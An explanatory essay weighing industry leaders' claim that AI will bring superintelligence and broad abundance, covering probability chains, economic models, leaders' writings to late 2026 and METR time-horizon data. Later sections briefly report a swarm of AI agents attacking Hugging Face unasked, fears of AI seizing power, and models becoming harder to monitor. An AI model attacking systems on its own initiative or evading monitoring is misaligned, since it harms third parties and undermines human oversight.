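# Whether advanced AI leads to superintelligence and broad economic abundance: the arguments and their evidential status

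## The claim, its steps and the terms it uses

Leaders of several AI companies claim that AI will soon carry out its own research, that this research will produce machines far more capable than people, and that those machines will make most of what people want cheap and plentiful for everyone. Sam Altman, in *The Gentle Singularity*, gives a short version. Altman runs OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, and he expects intelligence and energy to become "wildly abundant" in the 2030s. People who argue about the claim are often arguing about different parts of it. An engineer may doubt that AI can do original research, while an economist grants the research and doubts that wages will follow. Five steps separate these disputes:

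1. AI assistants, which respond when a person asks, become agents, which work towards a goal on their own.
2. Agents automate the research that makes AI better.
3. Automated research yields superintelligence, and the superintelligence does what people want.
4. Superintelligence raises economic output greatly.
5. The gains reach nearly everyone.

Any of these steps could fail even if the earlier ones came true. Agents might be good at office work but bad at research. Output might rise sharply while the income goes to whoever owns the data centres. Altman's own conditions are that people first solve alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people really want, and then keep superintelligence cheap, widely available and out of the control of any single company or country. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* argues that even a perfectly aligned system could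 be beyond people's control if it were vastly beyond their understanding, and so calls for limits on how far superintelligence surpasses them.

### The terms

An AI assistant answers a question or drafts a text on request, with a person directing each step. An AI agent pursues a goal over many steps without that direction, using tools such as a web browser or a code editor. For example, someone repairing a program with an assistant pastes in the error message, tries the suggested fix and reports the result. With an agent, they hand over the program and check later whether it works.

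People often use "agent" more loosely than that. Lassiter and Bent (2026) surveyed the research in *Defining AI Agents* and found no standard definition. The word is applied to systems that merely call a tool, systems that pursue a long objective independently, and systems that adapt their behaviour over time. OpenAI's definition stresses delegation ("systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf"), whereas the definition from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, stresses that the language model directs its own process and choice of tools. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) uses a stricter definition, under which an agent plans, adapts to uncertain outcomes and acts on its environment with little or no human oversight. An announcement that agents have arrived can therefore be true under a weak definition even if those agents cannot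 run a research project.

AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches people across most cognitive work. The choice of definition matters even more for this term. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) compares several definitions. OpenAI's founding charter refers to "most economically valuable work", without specifying which work counts or how much of it is "most". Other definitions require AI to match a typical worker in most professions, or the best human professionals at virtually every cognitive task. A system could meet the typical-worker standard years before the top-professional one. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) sets economics aside and compares AI with the core mental abilities of a well-educated person. It explicitly does not predict automation or the spread of AI through the economy, so whether a system meets this definition does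 not settle its effect on economic output.

Superintelligence is AI more capable than people, or than large organisations, across nearly all cognitive tasks. *AI as IA* (2025) quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition, an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) set a higher and more concrete standard in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report. Their superintelligence reliably outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with 2010 technology, and it finishes perhaps ten times sooner. They add that such a system would still face physical and mathematical limits, and that nobody can be certain it would cure ageing or restore the climate.

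Recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI speeds up the research that produces better AI, which then speeds up research again. People can still do some of that research. Altman calls using current tools to build better ones "a larval version" of the process, and distinguishes this from a system that rewrites its own code without help. Whether a partial version becomes a runaway one depends on how quickly further improvements become harder to find.

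Two economic measures belong to the later steps. Gross domestic product (GDP) is the market value of the final goods and services that an economy produces in a year, and GDP growth is its yearly rise after inflation. Total factor productivity is output per unit of labour and capital combined. Economists commonly relate the two like this:

growth of output = growth of total factor productivity + *a* × growth of capital + (1 − *a*) × growth of labour

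Here *a* is the share of income that goes to capital, often around a third. If the capital stock grows by 6% in a year while labour and productivity stay the same, output grows by about 2%. A boom in data-centre building can therefore raise GDP even if AI has not yet made any firm more productive, so a rise in GDP alone is weak evidence that AI is raising productivity.

### Three senses of "abundance"

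Abundance generally means that most things people want cost very little relative to their income. In arguments about AI, the word has three narrower meanings: cheap cognitive work, high GDP per person, and plenty for all. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, uses all three in his essay *The Future is for Everyone*, where he writes of intelligence becoming abundant, much greater economic growth, and an abundance that "can be shared by everyone".

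Cheap cognitive work means analysis, design, software and advice that cost almost nothing to produce. *AI and the Economy* (2026) predicts that AI will push costs in this direction, but notes that land, energy, physical resources and human time will stay limited. For example, a household that gets free legal advice would still have to pay rent.

Song (2026), in *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition*, works out how cheapness in one part of an economy affects scarcity in another. The paper is a preprint by a single author who relied heavily on generative AI for the derivations, and its numbers come from simulations, so it is best taken as a piece of reasoning to check. Its economy has an automated good that keeps getting cheaper, a good in fixed supply such as land, and a general resource that people can consume directly or turn into the automated good. Under the paper's assumptions about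 preferences,

total rent on the fixed good = (*β*/*γ*) × (*M* − *qX*)

where *M* is the total stock of the general resource, *q* the price of the automated good, *X* the quantity people use, and *β* and *γ* the weights they place on the fixed good and on the general resource. What matters is *qX*, total spending on the automated good. If its price falls tenfold and people use ten times as much, spending stays the same, no resources come free and land rent does not move. If use rises less than tenfold, people spend what they have saved partly on competing for land, and rents go up. The price of AI work could fall towards zero in either case. A price chart on its own therefore cannot tell us whether people's other wants have become easier to meet.

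GDP per person measures average output. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) reports that technological progress added around 1% a year to average incomes over the last century, which compounds to a factor of about 2.7 over a hundred years. Squeezing a century of such progress into a decade would be extraordinary by historical standards. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) points out that free AI services may bring large benefits while barely registering in GDP, because GDP counts what people pay. Cognitive work could therefore become cheap even if GDP figures were disappointing.

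Broad abundance means plenty for all, so it depends on distribution, which an average does not measure. Suppose ten people each earn 10 units. If one person's income rises to 110 and the rest still earn 10, average income doubles but nine people gain nothing. In Song's model, once use of the automated good has settled, a person's access to the scarce good is a weighted average of their share of the economy's purchasing power before land rent and their share of the land. With equal weights, someone with average purchasing power and no land gets half the average access, however cheap the automated good becomes. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* treats "radical shared abundance" as possible but says it is not guaranteed. *The Silent Consensus*, an essay on OpenAI's website that gives its author's personal views, imagines an economy whose companies need hardly any human labour. It says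 people might benefit tremendously, or a few might hold extraordinary wealth and power while the rest lose both.

### The arithmetic of a chain

A claim with several steps is true only if every step is, so its probability is that of the first step, times that of the second given the first, and so on. Suppose someone accepts that assistants are becoming agents and gives each of the four remaining steps a 70% chance, assuming the earlier ones have happened. The probability of the whole claim is then 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 24%, even though each step is more likely than not. For the whole claim to have even odds, each of the four steps would need a probability of about 84%.

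The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith reasoned this way about whether power-seeking AI systems will cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), he assigned his first four premises probabilities of 65%, 80%, 40% and 65%, which multiply to about 14%. His later premises lower the figure further. He also listed ways that multiplying probabilities like this can mislead, and these also apply to the case for abundance.

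One is that the steps are correlated. Multiplying the probabilities gives the exact answer if each is conditional on the earlier steps, but people find it hard to fully imagine that those steps have already happened. Suppose there is an even chance that intelligence is easy to scale up and use. If it is, each of the four steps has a 95% chance; if it isn't, each has a 45% chance. Each step considered in isolation then has a 70% chance, and multiplying the four together gives 24%. The true figure is 43%, because success at one step makes it more likely that intelligence is easy to scale up and use, which raises the chances of the later steps to roughly 79%, 86% and 90%.

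Splitting a claim too finely is similarly misleading. Forecasters hesitate to put 95% on anything, so each added premise tends to lower the total. A forecaster who splits the same four steps into eight and still gives each one 70% gets a total of 6%, though nothing about the world has changed. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, has discussed this pattern as the "multiple stage fallacy". Carlsmith takes the worry seriously and adds that using very few premises can also mislead, by obscuring how many things have to go right. The superintelligence step above, for example, requires both that the system exists and that it does what people want. A reader who puts 70% on each half should put 49% on the step. Carlsmith restated his argument with fewer premises, and again in terms of things going well, and looked for answers that held up across the versions.

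Abundance may also arrive without superintelligence or any further breakthrough at the frontier. Genewein and colleagues describe "Cognitive Industrialization", in which the abilities of today's AI become so cheap that routine mental work turns into a commodity, much as machine-made cloth did. The most direct result would be cheap cognitive work. This might also raise incomes widely, though the tasks that still need people could hold back everything else. The 24% is therefore a lower bound on the chance of abundance. If abundance still arrived in a fifth of the cases where a step in the argument failed, the total would be about 39%.

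### Four kinds of support

The probabilities in such a chain come from sources that vary considerably in strength. Measurement is the strongest, and the price of AI work is an example. Genewein and colleagues cite studies which found that the price of reaching a fixed score on a benchmark, a standard set of test problems, has fallen since 2023 by a factor of 5 to 10 a year in one estimate and 13 in another. These are observed prices, but they are for test problems, and a firm's real work may be harder to hand over to AI.

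Extrapolation extends a measured trend beyond the years observed. Genewein and colleagues use improvements in hardware and algorithms to derive a more cautious estimate, in which the cost of computing falls by a factor of four a year, and they extend it for a decade. A job that costs $1 billion in computing today would cost just under $1,000 after ten years. That figure depends heavily on the assumption that the trend lasts. If it ended after five years, the same job would cost about $1 million.

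A model's implication follows from the model's assumptions, whether or not they hold in the world. If the growth rate of AI capability rises with capability itself, the mathematics gives infinite growth in finite time, which is the literal meaning of "singularity". Genewein and colleagues call sustained growth of this kind a strong assumption and expect limits in any finite system to slow it long before that point. The growth models that economists apply to AI are evidence of this type too. *Probing the Improbable* (2008), a paper on estimating extreme risks, explains how to discount such results. If *A* stands for "the argument is sound", then

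P(outcome) = P(outcome given *A*) × P(*A*) + P(outcome given not *A*) × P(not *A*)

If a model gives abundance a 90% chance, and a reader thinks the model has a 50% chance of being sound and would have said 20% without it, the reader's estimate should be 55%. The reader has to judge P(*A*), the probability that the argument is sound, on grounds outside the model, because the argument itself cannot establish it.

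Assertion by an interested party is the weakest support. Elon Musk, whose companies build AI and humanoid robots, predicted "universal extremely high income" in an interview with the investor Ron Baron. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Predicts AI and Humanoid Robots Will Eliminate Scarcity* found no income figure, funding method or date in the remarks it reviewed. *Tỷ phú Elon Musk khẳng định AI sẽ bùng nổ quy mô* (2026), from the Vietnamese news site CafeF, reports that Musk also said in the interview that AI could add 20 to 30% to world GDP, or about $25 trillion. If he meant a one-off gain, it would equal roughly two decades of technological progress at 1% a year, which is large but far too little to satisfy every human need.

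People who run AI laboratories have a stake in the outcomes they forecast, but that does not make their forecasts false, and they see results before outsiders do. Some of them openly acknowledge the conflict of interest. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei (2024), who heads Anthropic, calls his predictions "guesses" and warns against "talking your book", a trader's phrase for praising what one already owns. When such a forecast comes with a measurement or model that others can check, that measurement or model should be the main evidence for it.

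## How industry leaders argue from assistants to abundance

In June 2025 Altman published *The Gentle Singularity*, which is still the fullest short statement of the claim. The post moves quickly between forecasts, reassurance and advice, but it contains an argument with six premises:

1. The hardest scientific discoveries behind today's AI have already happened, and they will carry progress much further.
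2. Systems built on those discoveries can already do real cognitive work as agents, and will soon produce new scientific insights.
3. AI research is cognitive work too, so these systems speed it up, and better systems speed it up more.
4. Robots will eventually build more robots, chip factories and data centres, so physical production will also accelerate.
5. Once machines build the data centres, the cost of intelligence will fall towards the cost of electricity.
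6. Intelligence and energy have long been the main limits on human progress. With plenty of both, and with good governance, people could in theory have anything else.

Industry leaders conclude that the world will grow richer very quickly in the 2030s, and that everyone can share in this wealth if developers first align AI and then make it widely available.

### How well Altman supports his premises

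Altman supports the first premise by pointing to recent progress. He writes that "the least-likely part of the work is behind us", referring to the insights that led to OpenAI models such as GPT-4 and o3. This progress is good evidence that the methods work, but weaker evidence of how far they will go. OpenAI said in *Planning for AGI and beyond*, a 2023 statement of aims, that progress could "hit a wall", but Altman's 2025 post leaves out that caveat.

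Altman puts dates on the second premise, and he sounds less sure with each year. He writes that 2025 "has seen" agents that do real cognitive work, 2026 "will likely" bring systems that can figure out novel insights, and 2027 "may" bring robots that can do tasks in the real world. In a 2026 podcast interview, he called AGI "very close" and expected robots to have their ChatGPT moment within two to three years, according to 龙's report for the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, *Altman复盘OpenAI最艰难一年*. That is later than 2027, but it is also a more demanding prediction, because robots could do useful tasks long before the public takes to them.

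The rest of the argument depends on the third premise, which requires only the "larval" form of self-improvement. If AI tools let researchers do a decade of research in a year, progress would be ten times faster, or 120 times faster if they could do it in a month. Altman raises both possibilities only as hypotheticals. His evidence that the process has begun is that scientists tell him they are two or three times more productive than before AI. He cites no survey or experiment, and people often misjudge how much time a tool saves them.

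Robots that build robots would form a second loop. Altman imagines people making the first million humanoid robots in the ordinary way, and the robots then digging and refining minerals, driving trucks and running factories. The effect depends on how long the fleet takes to double, which Altman doesn't specify. A million robots would become about a billion in ten years if they doubled every year, but only about ten million if each doubling took three years.

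Altman supports the fifth premise by noting that an average ChatGPT query uses about 0.34 watt-hours, roughly what an oven uses in a little over a second. If electricity costs 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, a dollar buys enough for about 29,000 queries. Even an agent whose job took as much energy as 100,000 queries would use only $3.40 of electricity. Most of the present cost must therefore come from chips, buildings, staff and profit, and Altman expects automation to reduce it. The premise also requires competition, because if only a few firms own data centres and demand is high, they can charge far more than their electricity costs them.

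Prices had already fallen a long way when he wrote. In an earlier post, *Three Observations*, quoted by Willison (2025), Altman says the cost of a given level of AI falls about tenfold every 12 months. He describes Moore's law, the long-running improvement in computer chips, as a doubling every 18 months, or about 1.6 times a year. He adds that lower prices lead to much more use. In Song's model, that extra use can cancel the saving.

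Altman says least about the sixth premise. He calls intelligence and energy the "fundamental limiters" on progress and, apart from the phrase "good governance", does not discuss land, time or political conflict. His claim also depends heavily on the qualifier "theoretically".

### How much can intelligence do?

Amodei addresses this gap in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). He thinks powerful AI could come as early as 2026, but he mostly sets aside whether and when it will arrive. He asks instead what would happen in the five to ten years afterwards. His "powerful AI" is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, works on its own for days or weeks, and runs as millions of copies at perhaps 10 to 100 times human speed. Amodei therefore assumes both agents and something close to superintelligence.

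Amodei rejects both the view that such a system would transform the world within seconds or days and the view that it would add very little because data and social obstacles already limit progress. He borrows the economic concept of marginal return, which is how much one more unit of something helps when everything else stays the same. An air force with no spare planes gains little from hiring more pilots. Similarly, more intelligence may achieve little if something else is limiting a project.

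Amodei lists five things that could limit what intelligence can achieve: the speed of the physical world (cells take time to grow, however clever the biologist is), missing data, inherently unpredictable problems, human rules and habits, and the laws of physics. Over longer periods, he expects intelligence to find ways around many of these limits, for instance by inventing a laboratory method that replaces a slow animal experiment. This is the best answer in any of the leaders' texts to the objection that thinking is not enough. He also concedes that the gains may at first be much smaller than the increase in intelligence.

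Biology is his main example. He estimates that about one major discovery a year, such as a new way to edit genes or observe cells, drives more than half of all progress in the field. He thinks a much larger number of talented researchers could make these discoveries at least ten times faster. He points out that the same few people often make several of them, many come from small projects, and some could have come much earlier. For example, biologists had known about CRISPR, a part of the bacterial immune system, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to see that they could use it to edit genes.

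These cases suggest that insight was scarce, but insight eventually succeeded in all of them, so they cannot show how many similar discoveries remain or how many promising ideas failed for lack of data. Amodei then guesses that a century of progress on mental illness could fit into five to ten years. Research and treatment, including any patient trials still needed, would have to move 10 to 20 times faster.

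Amodei's later writing brings the dates closer. His 2024 essay counts from the arrival of powerful AI. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that AI could cure most major diseases "in the next 5–10 years", counting from September 2026. But in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay from June 2026, he writes that a drug typically takes seven to eight years to get through American or European regulation. A cure within five years would therefore require much faster approval as well as a discovery, and he proposes reforms for that reason.

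He is less confident about economic growth than about medicine, because economies involve more human constraints. The only future growth rate he gives in the 2024 essay's discussion of development is 20% a year for poorer countries, which he calls a "dream scenario" that will not happen by default. Half would come from better economic decisions made with AI, and half from the spread of new technologies. As precedent, he cites several East Asian economies that grew by about 10% a year in the late 20th century.

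Amodei says growth of 20% a year would bring sub-Saharan Africa to China's current GDP per person in five to ten years. From his starting figure of about $2,000 a head, that rate gives about $5,000 after five years and $12,400 after ten. If the population also grew by 2.5% a year, the ten-year figure would be about $9,700. He also says much of the rest of the developing world would pass today's American level, which he puts at $75,000. To do that within ten years at the same rate, a country would need to start at about $12,000 a head.

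The 20% is also a rate for countries catching up, which can adopt technologies that already exist elsewhere, so it is weak evidence of how fast the richest economies could grow. Musk's figure of 20 to 30% for world GDP has no clear time period, which makes it hard to compare with the 20%.

### How the texts changed from 2021 to 2026

The leaders' case for abundance is older than ChatGPT. Altman's *Moore's Law for Everything* (2021) forecast that computer programs would read legal documents and give medical advice within five years, do assembly-line work within ten, and make scientific discoveries in the decades after that. By 2025 he had reversed the order of the last two and moved both earlier, forecasting new insights in 2026 and useful robots in 2027.

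Altman had already set out the economic reasoning in his essay *Moore's Law for Everything*. According to a reader's summary of the same title by nishio, the essay's central premise is that the price of many kinds of labour approaches zero once AI joins the workforce. An extract on the Lifeboat Foundation's *Moore’s Law for Everything* page includes Altman's warning that power would shift from labour to capital, and that most people would end up worse off if policy did not adapt.

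OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023) speaks of AGI "increasing abundance" and "turbocharging the global economy", and says a gradual transition is better than a sudden one. *Governance of superintelligence*, which OpenAI also published in 2023, calls it conceivable that within ten years AI will exceed expert skill in most fields and do as much productive work as one of the largest corporations. It also raises the possibility of limiting how much the most advanced AI may improve each year. The 2026 calls for a slower pace therefore had a precedent.

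The emphasis then moved to scaling, which means improving AI by giving it more computing power and data. In *The Intelligence Age*, Altman (2024) argued that scaling had brought humanity to the threshold of superintelligence. His main evidence was that deep learning "got predictably better with scale", as quoted in Lockwood's commentary on the essay, also titled *The Intelligence Age*. Altman thought superintelligence might arrive in "a few thousand days" (Morris, 2024, *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence could be just ‘a few thousand days’*). Counting from September 2024, 2,000 days would end in early 2030 and 4,000 in autumn 2035. Altman also said it might take longer, so almost no arrival date in the next two decades would contradict his forecast.

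Some leaders have given later dates. Lockwood also keeps a list of forecasts, in which Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, expects AGI to start to emerge between 2030 and 2035. The head of the Chinese company Baidu put it more than ten years away.

*The Gentle Singularity* was the most optimistic account of a smooth transition. In it, Altman described progress as "one smooth curve" and hoped to pass through superintelligence "uneventfully". By November 2025 OpenAI's tone had changed. The company said nobody should deploy a superintelligent system without robust ways to align and control it, according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI Warns of ‘Potentially Catastrophic’ Superintelligence Risks*. In January 2026 Amodei published *The Adolescence of Technology*. Semafor reported that he thought world-transforming AI could be two years away and might seize power, help autocrats or let individuals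 make biological weapons.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei called for AI companies to slow down for two reasons. First, AI had been improving "drastically faster" since roughly that summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. Second, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being asked to. Amodei feared that a more capable swarm with similar aims could take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months.

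He thinks slowing down would have made little sense in 2023, because researchers could not have learned much about controlling powerful models from the weak ones they had. They can learn much more from today's models, and he believes "an extra year or two" spent studying them could greatly reduce the danger. His plan starts with outside evaluators working inside each company, followed by coordination among democracies and then with authoritarian governments.

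The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reported that Altman agreed the industry should pace frontier AI development. According to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Musk and Hassabis also supported the proposal, but President Trump rejected a slowdown and China's *Global Times* called it an attempt to hold China back.

These calls rely on the same third premise as the argument for abundance, though they may look like a retreat from it. In 2025 Altman expected abundance to come through AI that speeds up AI research, and in 2026 that same prospect became Amodei's main reason to slow down. Amodei is now more confident that agents can automate research, and more worried about whether the resulting systems will do what people want. Someone who doubts that AI can improve itself has less reason to expect abundance or to accept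 that the warning is urgent.

Both companies went further on 30 November 2026. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposed laws that would include a speed limit on self-improvement. Anthropic also delayed the first main stage of training its next model by at least six weeks (Landymore, 2026, *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*). The same day, OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, which says the company would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control. Altman admitted that limits were "not a natural position" for him (NDTV Profit, 2026, *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question*).

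Altman was still optimistic soon afterwards, when he spoke of a "new renaissance" at an Amazon conference and predicted that the acceleration would continue through 2027, according to Business Standard's *AI progress 'astonishing', driving 'new renaissance'* (2026). One can forecast acceleration and still want limits on it, but effective limits would also delay any part of the abundance that depends on more capable AI.

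### What the texts argue and what they assume

The numbers in the table stand for the five steps of the claim: agents (1), automated research (2), aligned superintelligence (3), higher output (4) and gains for nearly everyone (5).

| Text | Steps it argues for | Evidence or reasoning | Steps it assumes or asserts | Main hedge or condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altman, *Moore's Law for Everything*, 2021 | 4 and 5 | AI makes labour cheap; taxes can spread the gains | 1 to 3 | Most people lose if policy does not adapt |
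| OpenAI, *Planning for AGI and beyond*, 2023 | The safety half of 3 | Gradual release lets society learn | 4 | Progress could stall |
| Altman, *The Intelligence Age*, 2024 | 3 | AI has improved predictably with scale | 4 | It may take longer; computing must become cheap |
| Amodei, *Machines of Loving Grace*, 2024 | 4 and part of 5 | Past discoveries in biology; growth in East Asia | 1 to 3 | The forecasts are guesses; 20% growth is a dream scenario |
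| Altman, *The Gentle Singularity*, 2025 | 1 to 4 | Existing systems; scientists' reports; energy per query | 5 | Alignment, wide access and good governance |
| Amodei, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, June 2026 | 3 and 5 | A decade of scaling; AI writes most code at major AI companies | 4 | Lasting job loss is possible |
| Amodei, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, September 2026 | 2 and the safety half of 3 | Faster progress since summer; the Hugging Face attack | 4 and 5 | Safety work needs more time |
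| OpenAI, *People must remain in control of the future*, November 2026 | The safety half of 3 | Models have become harder to monitor | 4 | Limits on how far AI surpasses people |

Scaling is the strongest evidence in the table. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei says that more than a decade of data supports the scaling laws, which relate computing power to an AI system's general abilities. If they hold for another year or two, he expects powerful AI. This forecast extrapolates from measured data, and it also needs an assumption about which score on the curve corresponds to doing a scientist's job.

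The evidence is thinner for the economic steps. Amodei writes that if AI can do most cognitive tasks far better than people, "it stands to reason" that growth could be extremely fast. That may be right, but he offers no model to support the inference, and his own list of limiting factors gives reasons for doubt. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026) complains in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei opens with AI's great potential and asserts, rather than argues, that things will go well if everyone does their job. The criticism fits the 2026 essays better than *Machines of Loving Grace*, which argues for its medical forecasts in some detail.

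Zuckerberg and Musk make stronger claims than the other two about the last step of the argument. Musk predicts very high incomes for everyone and offers the least support of the group.

### Where the leaders disagree

Altman uses history to predict how AI will affect jobs, but Amodei doubts that history is a good guide. In *The Gentle Singularity*, Altman accepts that whole classes of jobs will disappear but expects people to find new things to do, as they did after the industrial revolution. He suggests that a farmer from a thousand years ago would think many of today's jobs were fake. He also thinks people have a lasting advantage over machines because people care much more about other people than about machines.

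In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei replies that earlier machines replaced particular skills, whereas AI may replace human thinking in general, and much faster. He sees a "decent possibility" of large and lasting job loss despite everyone's efforts, and warns of an economy stuck on a "hypergrowth, hyper-inequality setting". The two views differ on whether enough tasks will remain that people do better than AI, or that customers want a person to do. A preference for human company could preserve much care work and teaching without protecting accountants' jobs. Both men expect growth to pay for help, though Amodei is more specific about long-term income support.

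They also disagree about who should hold the technology. Altman wants superintelligence spread widely. In a September 2026 post described in The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*, he named power concentrating in one person or company as one of two ways AI could go very badly. A 2026 Cheeky Pint interview with him is titled *Why Sam Altman is against a single superintelligence*. OpenAI also says it wants many companies to succeed.

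In 2024 Amodei proposed that a coalition of democracies gain at least a temporary lead in AI by scaling quickly and keeping advanced chips from its adversaries. The coalition would use AI for military superiority and share the benefits of AI with a growing group of countries that supported its strategy. Access to abundance would then depend partly on alliance, so some people would wait for it for reasons unrelated to cost. Amodei also sees dangers within democracies, and SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that he supports new civil-liberties laws and great caution over autonomous weapons and surveillance.

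The disagreement over pace is now about methods and how much delay is enough. Amodei rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He proposes a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company may use a significantly better model to improve its successors, and Anthropic will try a 14-day period.

In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Eli Lifland (2026) of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, estimates that a waiting period of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two months. The automation of nearly all white-collar work would be delayed by 3.5 to 5 months. A 14-day wait would delay these milestones by about two and four weeks respectively. Anthropic's six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities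 by only two or three days, because other research continues in the meantime. These figures come from a model with wide uncertainty, and Lifland thinks the estimate for Anthropic's delay is slightly too low. Even so, they suggest that the measures would barely alter the timetable for abundance.

Lifland wants an immediate pause in AI research, followed by a serious attempt at an international agreement. His dispute with Amodei depends on how long it takes to make superintelligence safe and how far the United States is ahead of China. If a year or two of extra work is enough, an American lead of that length might allow time for it. Lifland thinks the work will take many years and that the lead is far shorter.

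As safety methods and human abilities improve, OpenAI would loosen its proposed limit on how far AI can surpass people. Companies would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. OpenAI's preferred measure, used alongside other tests, is perplexity, which captures how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 10 means, roughly, that the model is as unsure of the next word as if it were choosing among ten equally likely ones, so lower is better. The first threshold would depend on whether people can still monitor the model. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, says this is getting harder because advanced models may do more of their reasoning without writing it down, according to Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*.

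A limit on capability could keep AI below superintelligence for as long as people cannot oversee anything stronger, whereas a waiting period postpones it. Cheap cognitive work could still spread under such a limit, but the faster cures, self-building factories and rapid growth in Altman's 2025 argument would have to come from systems that people can still understand and control.

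## From assistants to agents that work on their own

The leaders' argument starts with assistants becoming agents. An agent can use the same language model that answers questions in a chat window. It differs from an assistant mostly in the software around the model, which developers call a scaffold, and in the model's training to use that software well.

A scaffold gives the model tools, such as a web browser or a code editor. The model writes an instruction, the scaffold carries it out and returns the result, and the model writes its next instruction based on that result. This loop may run hundreds of times. Long jobs also require memory. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so an agent may keep notes in a file and reread them later. The agent also needs a plan, such as finding out why a program crashes before changing the code, and it has to check its own work, for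 instance by running the repaired program. An assistant needs much less of this because the person using it remembers the goal, chooses the next step and notices mistakes.

### Why small errors add up

If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and a single mistake ruins the job, it has about a 37% chance (0.99^100) of completing a 100-step job and about a 50% chance of completing a 69-step job.

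Now suppose the agent notices and repairs nine out of ten of its mistakes. Only one step in a thousand then leaves an uncorrected mistake, so the agent completes 100-step jobs about 90% of the time and 693-step jobs about half the time. It can handle jobs ten times as long as before, even though it makes mistakes just as often. This fits *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which attributes much of the recent progress of agents to greater reliability and a better ability to adapt to mistakes.

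### How METR measures a time horizon

That paper introduced the best-known measure of agents' progress, the time horizon. It comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR first pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs an AI agent six times on each task and scores most of the results automatically. Finally, it fits a curve that relates the agent's success rate to the logarithm of the human time. One way to write the curve is

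P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*H*)^*k*)

where *t* is the time the task takes a person, *H* is the 50% time horizon, and *k* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *H*, the agent succeeds half the time.

A two-hour horizon therefore describes how difficult a task is, not how long the agent works. When agents complete a task, they usually finish several times faster than people. Each task also has to be a single connected piece of work. METR would count a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as one-hour tasks, because a thousand people could split them up.

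The table gives METR's estimates for some leading models. The estimates up to Claude Opus 4.5 come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), and the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 comes from a listing in Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*.

| Model | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (first version) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 hour | 0.5 to 1.8 hours |
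| o3 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12.2 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | About 12 hours | Not listed |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | At least 16 hours | Beyond the reliable range |

The rise from 3.5 minutes to 16 hours is a more than 250-fold increase in the horizon, or about eight doublings in three years. In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in regularization, a statistical technique that keeps fitted curves from becoming too extreme, which lowered its estimates for recent models by up to 20%. Metavert lists Opus 4.5 at about 4.9 hours, 8% below the January figure. A correction of that size has little effect on the overall trend.

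The speed of the trend is less certain. In January METR put the doubling time at 196 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. At the slowest of these rates the horizon grows about 3.6-fold in a year, and at the fastest about 17-fold. The choice of tasks also affects the estimate. When METR expanded its suite from 170 to 228 tasks, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, partly because GPT-4 scored worse on the new suite and GPT-5 scored better.

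METR published its newest results, which use longer and more open-ended tasks, on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this time horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, it would grow tenfold in a year. The exponential trend has therefore continued past 16 hours, although METR estimated most of the human times in the new suite instead of measuring them.

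### The reliability gap

Few employers would hand over a week's work on the toss of a coin, so METR also reports an 80% horizon. If an agent were equally likely to make a fatal mistake in every minute of every task, its success rate would be 0.5^(*t*/*H*). Setting this to 0.8 gives

80% horizon = *H* × ln 0.8 / ln 0.5 ≈ 0.32 × *H*

A 50% horizon of 16 hours would then imply an 80% horizon of about 5 hours. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, by the author and investor Ramez Naam, gives a lower figure of 4 hours for Mythos Preview, based on METR's chart.

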